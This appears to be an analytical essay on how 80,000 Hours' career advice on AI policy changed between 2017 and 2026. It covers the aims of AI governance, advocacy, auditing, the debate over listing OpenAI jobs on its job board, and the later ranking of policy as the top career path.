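Fenwick's career review of June 2023 reached both people who had spent years preparing for AI policy and students who had only just heard of it. 80,000 Hours gives June as the first publication date in its archive of Fenwick's articles. Someone posted or added to the condensed version on the EA Forum later, because its reading list includes the interview with Ezra Klein that appeared on 24 July. The new review seems to have replaced Todd's 2021 review at the same web address, because an online bibliography still lists the 2021 review under its original title but with the 2023 summary.

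### From questions to aims

In 2017 Brundage mostly posed questions, such as how to avoid an arms race, how to distribute AI's benefits widely and how open research should be. By 2021 Todd had three aims: to share the benefits broadly, avoid making military competition worse, and get developers to work together on safety. 80,000 Hours kept versions of all three in 2023 and suggested three more. People in AI governance might try to prevent the deployment of any system that poses a significant and direct threat of catastrophe, or limit AI's effect on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. They might also slow the development and deployment of new systems if advances are likely to outpace people's ability to keep AI safe and under control.

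A developer could agree to Todd's three aims without giving up any particular product. But preventing a deployment or slowing development means stopping a company from doing something it wants to do, which usually takes a law or a lot of pressure. These two aims need many stakeholders, and Brundage had written that advocacy might become critical if the preferred solution needed them.

80,000 Hours made the aim of slowing AI conditional but did not say whether the condition held in 2023. A signer of that March's open letter calling for a six-month pause and someone who thought the letter absurd could both accept the sentence as written. They would disagree about how fast safety research was moving and how much evidence of danger should be enough to justify slowing AI.

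A slowdown also has downsides, and 80,000 Hours counted suppressing extremely beneficial technology among the ways to do harm. Whether the benefits outweigh the downsides depends partly on whether one counts people not yet born. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so if having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent more than about 13% of a year's deaths, someone who counts only the living should oppose the delay, while a longtermist would probably still favour it.

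The delay might not reduce the risk if only the most careful developer observed it, because its less careful rivals would then take the lead. Slowing AI safely therefore depends on another aim on the list, reducing the race between companies and between countries. Anyone who campaigned for a slowdown would need a view on who it should apply to.

### Six kinds of work

Brundage had divided the field into research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruitment. In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed government work, research, industry work, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing, and international work, and no longer treated recruitment as a separate category. Fenwick warned that some of the six might have no openings yet and expected people to move between them during their careers.

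#### Government

80,000 Hours still expected the US federal government to matter most, because of its global influence and its jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. Fenwick described three ways to make a career there. Some people start in junior roles and work their way up, while others become experts on one subject and move between government and think tanks, companies or universities. A few take a government job because they see a chance to do something useful right away, such as leading an important commission.

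Only this last way would have let a newcomer take advantage of the political interest in AI in 2023. 80,000 Hours generally advised against planning on it, but told readers to take a job working directly on AI if they could get one at the outset, for example with a lawmaker focused on AI. A junior aide in such an office would be helping to promote somebody's AI proposals within weeks, whereas two years earlier Todd had advised spending the first few years learning.

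Fenwick also explained how a junior official can become influential, which some people call getting visibility. She uses her post to find out who affects the policy she cares about, gets herself invited to other agencies' meetings, and socialises with people who work on it. If she becomes the recognised expert on some important but neglected aspect, those people are more likely to include her at important moments. Klein had said that about seven people matter on any given subject, and Fenwick described practical steps for becoming one of them.

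Policy work suits some people badly. 80,000 Hours had advised people who went into policy hoping to make a difference, then burned out and left. Congressional staff tend to work long hours on many subjects, most of them unrelated to AI.

#### Research

80,000 Hours put research first in 2017. Research remained a high priority in 2023, but the organization now mainly wanted concrete proposals for reducing the biggest threats. It also suggested legal research on whether a proposed policy was feasible, technical research on how to govern computing power, surveys of public opinion to help people communicate, and forecasting AI progress, as the research group Epoch AI does. Theoretical work on what advanced AI would mean for society was still welcome but came last on the list.

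Beginners could test themselves by writing a response to an existing proposal, or by looking into a question that few people had studied, and then asking people in the field for comments. Fenwick thought this could make sense for "maybe a month or a bit longer", but seldom for much more without funding or really encouraging feedback. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, roughly a third of the upper end of the 50 to 500 hours that Nick Beckstead had suggested in the 2017 guide. With the shorter test, beginners risk less time, but slow starters have less chance to show what they can do.

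80,000 Hours thought it might be highly valuable for tenured professors to switch to AI governance, partly because their position could give them a credible platform for promoting important ideas. It was less keen on an ordinary academic career for people just starting out, who would have to follow their universities' priorities in the vague hope of doing important research one day.

#### Companies and auditors

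Industry work means making and carrying out policy inside AI companies, from the policy team up to the board. Third-party auditing was the most clearly new category. It barely existed as a job in 2017, when there were few general-purpose models to inspect. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested the latest chatbot models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. According to 80,000 Hours, the center's staff looked for dangerous capabilities in a controlled environment, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The center also planned to develop ways to check whether a model would behave as its users intended. This is harder than showing that a model has a dangerous ability, which takes only one demonstration, because good behaviour in a test is only limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

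Auditors might also inspect a company's computing power, its information security, the data it uses for training and what customers do with its models. Governments often rely on outside auditors because they lack the expertise or cannot afford to hire it. Most of these jobs would require technical skill, but someone also has to manage relations between the companies and the government. Fenwick thought people who had worked in both would contribute a lot.

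Auditing work depended on laws that did not exist. Without a legal requirement, a company could decline an audit or choose an auditor it expected to be lenient. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings, so a reader who trained as an auditor in 2023 was betting that legislators would create demand for the work.

#### International work

80,000 Hours thought in 2019 that policy work in the European Union was likely to be valuable. The 2023 review gives a good reason for this: a government can influence companies headquartered elsewhere. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the EU's data protection rules affect how companies behave well beyond Europe, and that some researchers expected its AI rules to have the same influence, known as the Brussels effect.

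Other countries could make developers liable for the harm their systems do, or pay for safety research. They might also help reduce tension between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours expected AI treaties and international regulations eventually, and compared them with the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It did not think this work was generally as valuable as work in the US government, but many readers could not or would not move to Washington.

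### Advocacy and the case for independent groups

80,000 Hours grouped advocacy with lobbying in 2023 and described the uses of advocacy more fully than Brundage had. Advocates can promote a neglected proposal that researchers have worked out, and show politicians that the public would support it. They can also explain complicated ideas to journalists and officials, and press companies directly to be more careful.

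They can also discourage irresponsible behaviour by individuals. Fenwick's example was spreading powerful open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify. He thus took a definite position on openness, a question Brundage had treated as unsettled. Someone more worried about a few companies controlling AI than about misuse would have reason to campaign for openness.

Whom an advocate should work for depends on how far companies can be trusted to support good rules. The companies may well understand the technology and its dangers better than anyone else. If they are willing to back regulation that benefits everyone, a reader could join one or lobby for the whole industry. If commercial interests distort their advice too much, 80,000 Hours thought it might be better to join or start a group that was independent of the industry, funded by donors or foundations, and able to oppose what the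 companies wanted.

Fenwick illustrated this with the example of a slowdown. He wrote that, from an impartial point of view, it might at some point be best to slow or halt the development of more powerful models, and that advocates could demand this of companies or governments. People with strong connections to the companies, he noted, might find it difficult even to reach that conclusion, let alone campaign for it. A lobbyist whose friends and salary both come from an AI company could honestly find the arguments for a halt unconvincing.

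Foundation money does not guarantee independence either. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy while he was on Anthropic's board. Independent groups also know less about unreleased systems than the companies do, so they have to rely on auditors, leaks or the companies themselves. 80,000 Hours thought a mixture of industry lobbyists and outside advocates might produce the best results. The industry was already organising by August, when the 80,000 Hours newsletter reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies said would promote safe and responsible development. The companies could easily pay people to argue their side, so an extra person was probably more useful to an independent group.

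#### Few jobs and several ways to fail

In 2023 there was no large public movement to regulate AI or reduce its risks, and 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy. It expected interest to grow and suggested that readers start building career capital and testing their fit for roles "down the line". So even for advocacy, the usual advice was to prepare. That works for someone who wants a job in an existing campaign, but a movement also needs founders, who have to start before it is large. Fenwick mentioned creating organisations as an option but said little about how to do it.

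Some people needed less preparation. Journalists and activists already knew how to communicate, and people who had campaigned for other causes could pass on what they had learned. Readers could also join a political campaign or stand for office, though Fenwick warned that party politics could polarise opinion about AI and would limit their influence when their party was out of power.

He gave several reasons why advocacy might backfire. Drawing attention to a cause can provoke a backlash, some kinds of rhetoric alienate people or divide them along party lines, and an advocate who spreads a mistaken message can discredit others as well as herself. These reasons are all plausible, but like Brundage before him, he gave no example of AI advocacy that had done such damage.

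80,000 Hours advised people to learn the subject deeply before speaking in public and to consult others first, particularly those they respected but might disagree with about tactics. This is better advice than simply asking colleagues, because people who share an advocate's assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes, and someone with a different approach is more likely to notice them.

#### What an advocate does

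80,000 Hours has since published a separate career review of advocacy. *AI safety advocacy*, which is undated but later than September 2025, describes the work mainly as finding shared interests and building coalitions around them. Advocates have to know who will make a decision, whom that person listens to, and why it would make sense for that person to act. They may meet lawmakers' staff about an amendment, bring together groups that share a concern, or organise volunteers to call their representatives.

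Its main example is a Californian law on the safety of advanced AI. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced a bill that would have required companies to test models before release and made them liable for certain harms. Advocacy groups including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project helped get it through the legislature, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it that September. He set up a panel to suggest an alternative, and the panel recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener and his allies used these ideas in a second bill, SB-53. They limited it to the largest companies and removed a requirement for outside audits, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

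The process took about 19 months, and the groups whose bill had failed were better placed to pass the next one because they already had a coalition and had done much of the groundwork. This is some evidence that an imperfect early proposal doesn't ruin the chances of a later one. But it is a single success, described by an organisation that recommends the career, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is often hard to tell which group deserves the credit. The concession on audits was a setback for anyone who had followed the 2023 advice to train as an auditor.

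Advocates do not always need a bill of their own. In 2025, AI safety groups joined child safety campaigners, artists and state officials to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulations, and they could have done so even if good proposals had been scarce.

### Small edits to the US article

80,000 Hours revised its article on US policy careers in July 2023, giving it the same six aims as the career review. It also cut "one day" from the summary's 2019 description of roles that "may one day allow" people to do the most relevant work, so that work no longer sounds distant.

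The removal of "one day" is weak evidence on its own, because most of the other changes to the summary make it more cautious. "There is room for hundreds of people" became "there is potentially room". The original mentioned a chance of having little social impact, and the revision calls that chance significant. The original also said the best long-term posts were closed to readers who were not American, while the revision calls them "much harder for you to get". Whoever made these edits may have cut "one day" for brevity.

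In the body of the article, 80,000 Hours still told readers that they did not have to work on AI at first, and could study or take an unrelated job at the Department of Defense to gain the experience they would need later. But it added that, with interest in AI growing, it might be better to build career capital that "does directly touch on AI" or on new technology more generally. This gave a graduate a reason to choose a lawmaker who worked on technology over one who worked on farming, even if the office was less prestigious. She would learn the subject and meet the people who worked on it, and she might be present when a bill came up.

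This advice also has drawbacks, because jobs that involve AI are fewer and attract more applicants, and someone who rises quickly in another area may end up with more influence. The advice makes most sense for people who expect the important decisions to come soon. Someone who expects them in 20 years has time to take whichever job teaches her most about government.

The revised article is also more specific about where those decisions might be made. Brundage had named one congressional committee as an example of a useful place to work. 80,000 Hours listed 16 committees by 2023, along with many agencies, including the Commerce Department's CHIPS office, which manages subsidies for American chip factories and did not exist in 2019. However, Fenwick acknowledged in the career review that nobody could tell which government bodies would be most important in five years.

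80,000 Hours was more reluctant to say what officials should do once they were in government. It thought work on visa restrictions for AI talent, controls on foreign investment in AI start-ups and government spending on AI research was particularly useful, because all three affect the race to develop AI. But it did not say whether the government should increase or reduce any of them. It also listed a possible licensing regime as something to work on without taking a position on it, so an official could follow this advice and still support the wrong policies.

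### A longer list of ways to do harm

In 2017 Brundage warned that people might encourage an arms race or discredit the field. In 2023, in addition to its warnings about advocacy, 80,000 Hours gave seven examples of how people might do harm. Someone might, for instance, promote a policy at the expense of a better one, enact a policy that has the opposite of its intended effect, set a precedent that dangerous people later exploit, fund an AI project that turns out to be dangerous, or suppress a very useful technology. Talking about AI's risks could also raise tension between countries. Brundage was concerned about people who promote AI as a strategic advantage, but this warning also covers safety advocates, for instance if they dwell on what a rival state might do with AI.

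The remaining example was suggesting, even indirectly, that people are managing the risks when they are not, or that the risks are lower than they are. Neither Brundage nor Todd had mentioned this. An auditor could do it by approving a model after a shallow test, and a politician could do it by announcing a new safety office that has no power to stop anything. A careful researcher could also do it by playing down her worries so that officials take her seriously.

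The earlier warnings about sounding sensational, starting a race or acting alone had mostly made saying less look like the responsible choice. Once false reassurance counts as harm, silence has risks too. If an official asks a safety researcher whether the companies have the problem under control, and she privately thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a vague and soothing answer may do more damage than an alarming one. She has to work out what she believes and how to say it accurately.

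Fenwick conceded that it may never be very clear whether people are making these mistakes, because they have to act with incomplete information. He repeated general advice from 80,000 Hours' article on accidental harm, such as to avoid actions that are hard to reverse and projects beyond one's abilities. 80,000 Hours still gives such warnings in its newer review of government work, where it says that the path carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most others in AI governance, and that officials may find it hard to know whether a policy they helped to enact did any good.

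### How far the advice changed

The table sets the 2017 guide and the 2021 review against the two guides of 2023.

| | 2017 and 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Avoid an arms race, share the benefits, get developers to cooperate on safety | The same, plus preventing dangerous deployments, limiting nuclear and biological risks, and slowing AI if safety cannot keep up |
| Timing | Carrying out long-term policy would probably not be critical for years | Opportunities may be opening, so experience that touches AI directly may be better |
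| Advocacy | Worth less than research for now; newcomers should not push specific proposals | One of six kinds of work, though with few openings |
| Proposals | Few good ones to promote | Some promising ones, but few ready to adopt |
| Harm | Encouraging an arms race, discrediting the field, acting alone | A longer list, including false reassurance and suppressing useful technology |

The biggest change was for people who already had experience. The 2021 review offered little advice on how, for example, a congressional aide who knew how bills pass could use that knowledge. In 2023, 80,000 Hours told such people that advocacy was a legitimate use of it and that they might set up an independent group, perhaps even one that campaigned to slow AI down. It also replaced Todd's instruction not to push for a specific proposal in the first few years with warnings about ways to do so badly.

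The advice for students changed much less, and most of it would have fit in Brundage's 2017 guide. 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers to get excellent at something that suited them, rather than aim for a specific job they thought would do a lot of good. They were to build up skills, contacts and credentials to use when an opportunity was "ripe". It also encouraged them to apply for many jobs and learn from the rejections.

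But the same advice had become riskier to follow. A student who began six years of study and junior jobs in autumn 2023 would be ready in late 2029. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone else settles the question she hopes to influence, there is a 53% chance that it will still be open after six years. If interest in AI in 2023 had raised the yearly chance to 20%, that falls to 26%. 80,000 Hours partly allowed for this by steering people towards jobs that involved AI, where they could be useful while they learned. It did not tell students to shorten their training, or say how soon they should start using it once they had finished.

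80,000 Hours reversed its position on whether advocacy was worth doing yet, but largely kept its view of who should do it. Leaving advocacy mainly to experienced people is reasonable if enough of them respond. But there were few of them, and many had government jobs that restrict what they can say in public, so most of the campaigning would fall to beginners or people from outside the community.

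The later advocacy review goes somewhat further. In it, 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, and reports that groups sometimes struggle to find good candidates. It suggests that people without experience might spend a year in a job such as legislative staffing, lobbying or public relations before they apply, far less training than policy careers usually require. It warns that one badly run meeting with a lawmaker's staff can reduce other groups' access, but also that overly cautious advocates may play down how serious an issue is or miss their opportunity. It rates advocacy "sometimes recommended", a step below government work, and leaves readers to decide which policies to support.

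## Advice on taking jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at AI companies since 2017, but it has changed its mind about which jobs to recommend, and it became much more cautious after a series of events at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. Someone who wants to campaign for stricter rules on AI companies can learn a lot by working at one first, but may also leave with shares in it, close friends on its staff and a contract that limits what they can say.

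### Companies before Washington

In the current version of the 2017 guide, Brundage is confident in recommending only safety, ethics, policy and security work at DeepMind, and only the policy, safety and security teams at OpenAI. He puts no such limit on Google Brain, then Google's other main AI research group. He also advises people who want to put policy ideas into practice to rank Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high among places to work, because he expects private companies to keep driving AI progress for at least the near future.

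The limits on DeepMind and OpenAI jobs may not have been in the original guide. They appear in a list of employers that also includes GovAI, which did not exist under that name when the guide came out, so someone has edited the list. The edits were probably made before Google Brain merged with DeepMind in April 2023, since the two still have separate entries. The limits are therefore good evidence of 80,000 Hours' early advice, but weaker evidence of what Brundage wrote in June 2017.

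In its article on US policy careers, 80,000 Hours recommends a policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. That list must have been written after January 2019, because Anthropic did not exist then and Meta was still called Facebook. The ranking may be older than the list. 80,000 Hours adds that a government job might make sense later, for example if the US government decided to take a more active role in AI, and this seems to have been written before the summer of 2023. But the forum summary of Bowerman's article includes the heading "Arguments against" but none of the arguments, so 2019 is a plausible but unconfirmed date for the ranking.

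80,000 Hours gives five reasons for the preference. The best supported is that people learn more about AI at a leading company than almost anywhere else. A policy analyst in Washington usually first sees a new model when the public does, while an analyst at the company can talk to the people who built it. But the company analyst may not be free to use what she learns. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post arguing against joining these companies, points out that a binding agreement could stop staff from taking an important safety discovery elsewhere.

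80,000 Hours also argues that the companies are likely to matter more to AI's development than the US government, at least in the immediate term. That was hard to dispute in 2019 and probably still true in 2023, but working at a company doesn't necessarily let someone change its decisions. A company's policy staff deal largely with governments, and other people decide what to train and when to release it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review that 80,000 Hours substantially rewrote in August 2024, says that the hope of influencing a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to work there.

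Another argument is that companies have fewer senior people, so each has more influence over AI, but this also means there are fewer senior posts to rise to. Suppose a company has 10 senior people and an equally important government department has 100. Each senior person at the company has ten times as much influence, but if the same number of entrants compete in each place, an entrant at the company is a tenth as likely to reach a senior post. The argument therefore helps someone who already has two offers at the same level, but not a graduate choosing which career to start.

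80,000 Hours thinks company staff are also less likely than government officials to have to spend years on unimportant problems to be promoted. Senior officials do need to know many subjects besides AI. Nearly all of a company policy team's work concerns AI, but some of it may involve resisting rules that the employee privately thinks are good.

The claim that moving from a company into government is relatively easy has held up worst. 80,000 Hours now warns that governments and independent evaluators might worry about an applicant's time at an AI company, especially if she still has a financial stake in it. Pay at these companies usually includes shares. A government that needs expertise may hire her anyway, but the more it wants to regulate her old employer, the more her independence will matter.

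In the US article, 80,000 Hours also gives a counterargument, saying that work inside key governments is more neglected than work in the top companies. This ought to count heavily because the organisation favours neglected work, but 80,000 Hours does not weigh it against the five reasons.

### Making AI more capable to make it safer

The main objection to working at an AI company is that the work may speed up a dangerous technology. "Capabilities" are what AI systems can do, and a capabilities role is one that increases them. If researchers need time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, anyone who brings it closer leaves them less of it. Engineers who train larger models do this most directly. Salespeople and fundraisers also do it, because the money they bring in pays for the next model. A policy adviser contributes less, but may still speed up development if she persuades officials not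 to interfere with the company.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities. He chose people he thought were well informed and knew to have a range of views, and 11 answered. Their replies, published in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, differ widely in their starting points. One expert wished the companies would slow down somewhat, with qualifications. Another thought the considerations on each side were of similar size, and a third began from the view that nobody had any plan for stopping advanced AI from destroying the world. In Hilton's (2023) summary of the case in favour, capabilities work can give more people who worry about AI the relevant skills, and help them to cooperate and set norms. Because he picked people who disagreed, the collection is a good guide to the arguments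 but doesn't reliably show how common each view was among experts.

One of the experts tried to quantify the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add 1/6,000 to the field's effort. The expert thought the safety benefits of having a well-trained, well-connected person were likely to be much larger than this harm.

A 1/6,000 share of the work on advancing AI can still matter a great deal if the total effect is large enough. Suppose the 6,000 people move AI forward by one year every year. An extra person of average ability then brings every later system forward by about an hour and a half for each year she works. If a full year's delay would save 8 million lives on average, as in the earlier example of a slowdown, each year of her work would lead to about 1,300 deaths. The expert may still be right, since far fewer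 people work on safety and one more makes a bigger difference there. The expert also believed that speeding up AI at that stage did little to reduce safety. If so, the figure of 8 million is too high.

The expert said this argument does not apply to large actors, such as major companies and funders. An adviser with thousands of readers is in a similar position, because if 60 of those readers accept the argument and take capabilities jobs, the field grows by 1%.

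### The review of June 2023

80,000 Hours published its own view that June in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which Hilton also wrote. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". A job at one of these companies could be the best option for some readers and very harmful for others.

One argument for joining was that a careful company that stayed near the front of the field could use early, safe systems to help with safety research, design tests for danger, warn others if its own models failed them, and lobby for useful laws. A careless company could create hype, draw in reckless competitors or build the system that caused the catastrophe. Even a careful one had to keep making its models more powerful to keep its position. 80,000 Hours compared this to walking a tightrope and admitted that outsiders could not easily tell who was managing it. It still thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind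 and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety", but it would not say which was best, and it told a reader who asked for help choosing between them that it had no confident view.

80,000 Hours thought that for people early in their careers, the largest effect of taking such a job was probably on their career capital, because a junior employee does little good or harm. Its best guess was that broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, but it gave several reasons for doubt. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which work will help safety. Slowing down could also backfire by creating a "hardware overhang". If companies hold back their models while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, they can later use all of that computing power at once, and AI may then advance too fast for anyone to adapt. 80,000 Hours concluded that it should sometimes recommend roles that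 might do harm by advancing capabilities, though it was hugely uncertain about the ethics and could easily change its mind.

In February 2024 Hilton wrote that a job at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and gave this as the core reason for listing such roles on the job board. 80,000 Hours was now treating ordinary company jobs as a form of training, which went beyond the limits in Brundage's 2017 guide.

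The guidance recommended safeguards for people considering jobs at AI companies. It advised readers to avoid work on making large training runs more efficient, and probably marketing and fundraising too, unless they felt "awesome" about the company. It also advised them to discuss any job with others before taking it, spend time with safety researchers outside the company, and be ready to leave. It suggested saving at least 6 to 12 months' expenses, and said that people who were unusually sensitive to incentives or social pressure should probably not apply. Some experts had warned that employees can come to worry less about safety because their colleagues do, without hearing a good argument for it.

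Two of these safeguards, consulting former employees and building up savings, were weaker than they looked. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or saying that they had signed. A reader who followed 80,000 Hours' advice to consult a former employee therefore had no way of knowing whether that person was free to answer. Savings could make up for a lost salary, but people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than a year's expenses.

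### The dispute over the job board

On 9 May 2024, 80,000 Hours' review, now called *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, still described the three companies as reasonably inclined towards safety. By then OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team left that spring, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it.

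On 3 July the forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising any OpenAI jobs. He cited the broken promise, the secret agreements and former board member Helen Toner's account of how Altman had misled the board. He thought some people might still do good at OpenAI, but only if they had unusual skill and understood the company well, and that a job board would send many others there too. He did not object to 80,000 Hours discussing the choice in a long article. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought the case was less clear.

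Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After that spring's news, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work. He thought security staff would do good even at a reckless company, because it was better for the world if nobody stole its models.

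Raemon and Barnes disagreed over whether to trust OpenAI's descriptions of its safety research jobs. Raemon examined an advertisement for an alignment researcher, who would work on getting AI to do what people intend, and thought it 60% likely that the job was mainly a capabilities role under another name. Barnes did not expect the descriptions to be straightforward lies. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less about safety. This test is fair, but a reader who took the job would have worked there for a year before it gave a result.

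Even on Raemon's odds, the listing could be worthwhile. If a genuine safety job does one unit of good, a 40% chance of a genuine job outweighs a 60% chance of a mislabelled one as long as the mislabelled job does less than two-thirds of a unit of harm. Someone who accepts the NeurIPS argument will think the harm is far smaller than that, while someone who thinks nobody has a plan to survive advanced AI will think it is larger, and reading the advertisements more carefully won't resolve their disagreement.

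Another commenter, Elizabeth, raised an objection that did not depend on these values, arguing that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone who learned of its safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be good at them. Elizabeth thought the listing would mainly encourage people who already knew about the jobs and were hesitating. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended the idea of listing good roles at bad organisations, said he would not object to dropping the safety posts for that reason. Elizabeth acknowledged that security specialists might be different, because they might not think of applying to OpenAI.

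Several people doubted that readers would distinguish between listing a job and endorsing the employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed two lists, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another for roles that might do good anyway. He said he would be more inclined to think the existing approach was good if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of users took a listing as an endorsement. The commenter Remmelt complained that he had first raised the matter privately 14 months earlier, and that 80,000 Hours had taken down only one listing and sent him links to its articles. The earlier post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* had made a similar complaint, that some of the advertised jobs looked like policy lobbying or engineering support and carried no warning about the companies.

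80,000 Hours kept listing jobs at OpenAI but changed how it described them. On 5 July, it said in a note that it "recommended" specific positions there and did not necessarily recommend others. By 8 August, it had changed "recommended" to "posted" and referred readers to concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. Raemon called this an improvement, though Barnes suspected they still disagreed on important things.

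### The advice since August 2024

80,000 Hours had decided in May to revise the career review as well. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explained that the organisation did so because the events of the past year had made it more concerned about these jobs. The recommendation is still "it's complicated", but the default advice is now to avoid most roles, including sales, operations and human resources as well as capabilities research, unless readers strongly trust the company's leadership and structure. The exceptions, which are close to the 2017 list, are roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as safety research, security and some governance jobs.

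It also answers the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway. A company offering someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate would. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done. And if she believes the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives her a reason not to do it even if someone else would.

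80,000 Hours makes an exception for governance jobs, but warns that governance staff are helping to write the rules for their own employer and its competitors. It thinks these staff often do useful work and credits them with contributing to President Biden's executive order on AI. It also believes Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to strengthen its safeguards led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to produce similar ones. This is a good example of influence from inside a company, although companies that copy a policy can still break it.

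80,000 Hours has its own conflict of interest. It refers readers to Holden Karnofsky's article on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and a footnote says that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours tells readers to discount what companies and their staff say about safety and to look instead for costly actions, such as large expenditures. The same caution applies to advice from people close to the companies.

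People can now gain the same experience in more places without ties to AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. These organizations give staff less access to unreleased models than AI companies do, and the government institutes pay less. They are probably better training for someone who expects to join an advocacy group independent of the industry, the kind of group 80,000 Hours made a case for in 2023.

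The company review has changed little since. A September 2026 copy covers OpenAI's 2025 legal fight over control by its nonprofit, but it still names the leading companies as of summer 2024. The US policy article now links to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide for newer advice, but it still recommends a company post over a similar one in Washington and says that moving into government afterwards should be fairly easy.

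## AI policy as the top-ranked career path, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of recommended careers. Technical AI safety research, previously first, moved to second. That same month, 80,000 Hours began advising readers to avoid most jobs at AI companies.

### Why policy moved up

When 80,000 Hours first recommended AI policy, very few jobs dealt with the problems it cared about most, and the work was largely "researching nascent ideas". By 2024 it thought this was no longer true. Governments had held international summits on AI and restricted exports of AI chips, and the number of jobs in the field was growing quickly.

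Experts had become particularly interested in technical AI governance, which means using technical knowledge to shape policy. For example, a government that wants to stop companies releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon needs people to design a test for that ability, decide which result should block a release, and make sure a developer can't pass by coaching the model. Compute governance, meaning control over who can use large amounts of computing power, raises similar problems, such as which chips to count. People were also debating whether a company should have to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe, before deploying the model.

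In 2017, Brundage wanted AI researchers to move into policy because so few had done so. By 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Their choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because people known to 80,000 Hours often read the same forums and ask the same advisers.

80,000 Hours also argued that policy could reduce dangers other than losing control of AI, such as deliberate misuse and stable totalitarianism. Policy might also give safety researchers more time, and would probably be needed to make companies use the results. Brundage had made the last point in 2017, so it doesn't explain why policy moved up seven years later. The growth in jobs and governments' greater willingness to act are better explanations.

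Some signs of that willingness soon faded. 80,000 Hours announced the new ranking in the week that California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed a month later. In 2025 President Trump rolled back Biden's broad controls on chip exports. But 80,000 Hours had also cited the industry's resistance to regulation as a reason for more people to enter the field, so setbacks like these could strengthen its case as easily as weaken it. An extra person may well be more useful when the opposition is strong. But if progress and resistance both count in favour of a career, political news is a weak test of the advice.

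80,000 Hours did not estimate how much better policy was than technical research. It said research would still easily be the best option for many people, so a gifted programmer who disliked politics had little reason to switch.

### The decision to concentrate on AGI

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that the whole organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI. It would keep its existing articles on other problems but write few new ones. It thought AGI could arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people could still affect how it turned out while the rules and customs around it were unsettled.

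80,000 Hours has since changed its view of how soon AGI might arrive. It originally wrote on the EA Forum that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Some time after January 2026 it replaced this with "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period more than an even chance. The forecast on its May 2026 strategy page is vaguer. 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner, but says in a footnote that it chose cautious dates so that the page would not go out of date quickly. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a new book by Todd in 2026, cited leading researchers who see a 60% chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. Depending on which of these forecasts they read, students could reach very different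 conclusions about how long they have to prepare.

80,000 Hours also shortened its "Long-term AI policy" label to "AI policy" sometime after August 2025, when its archive page *All content tagged "Long-term AI policy"* still used the longer name. The old label makes less sense for an organisation that thinks far more advanced AI may be less than ten years away.

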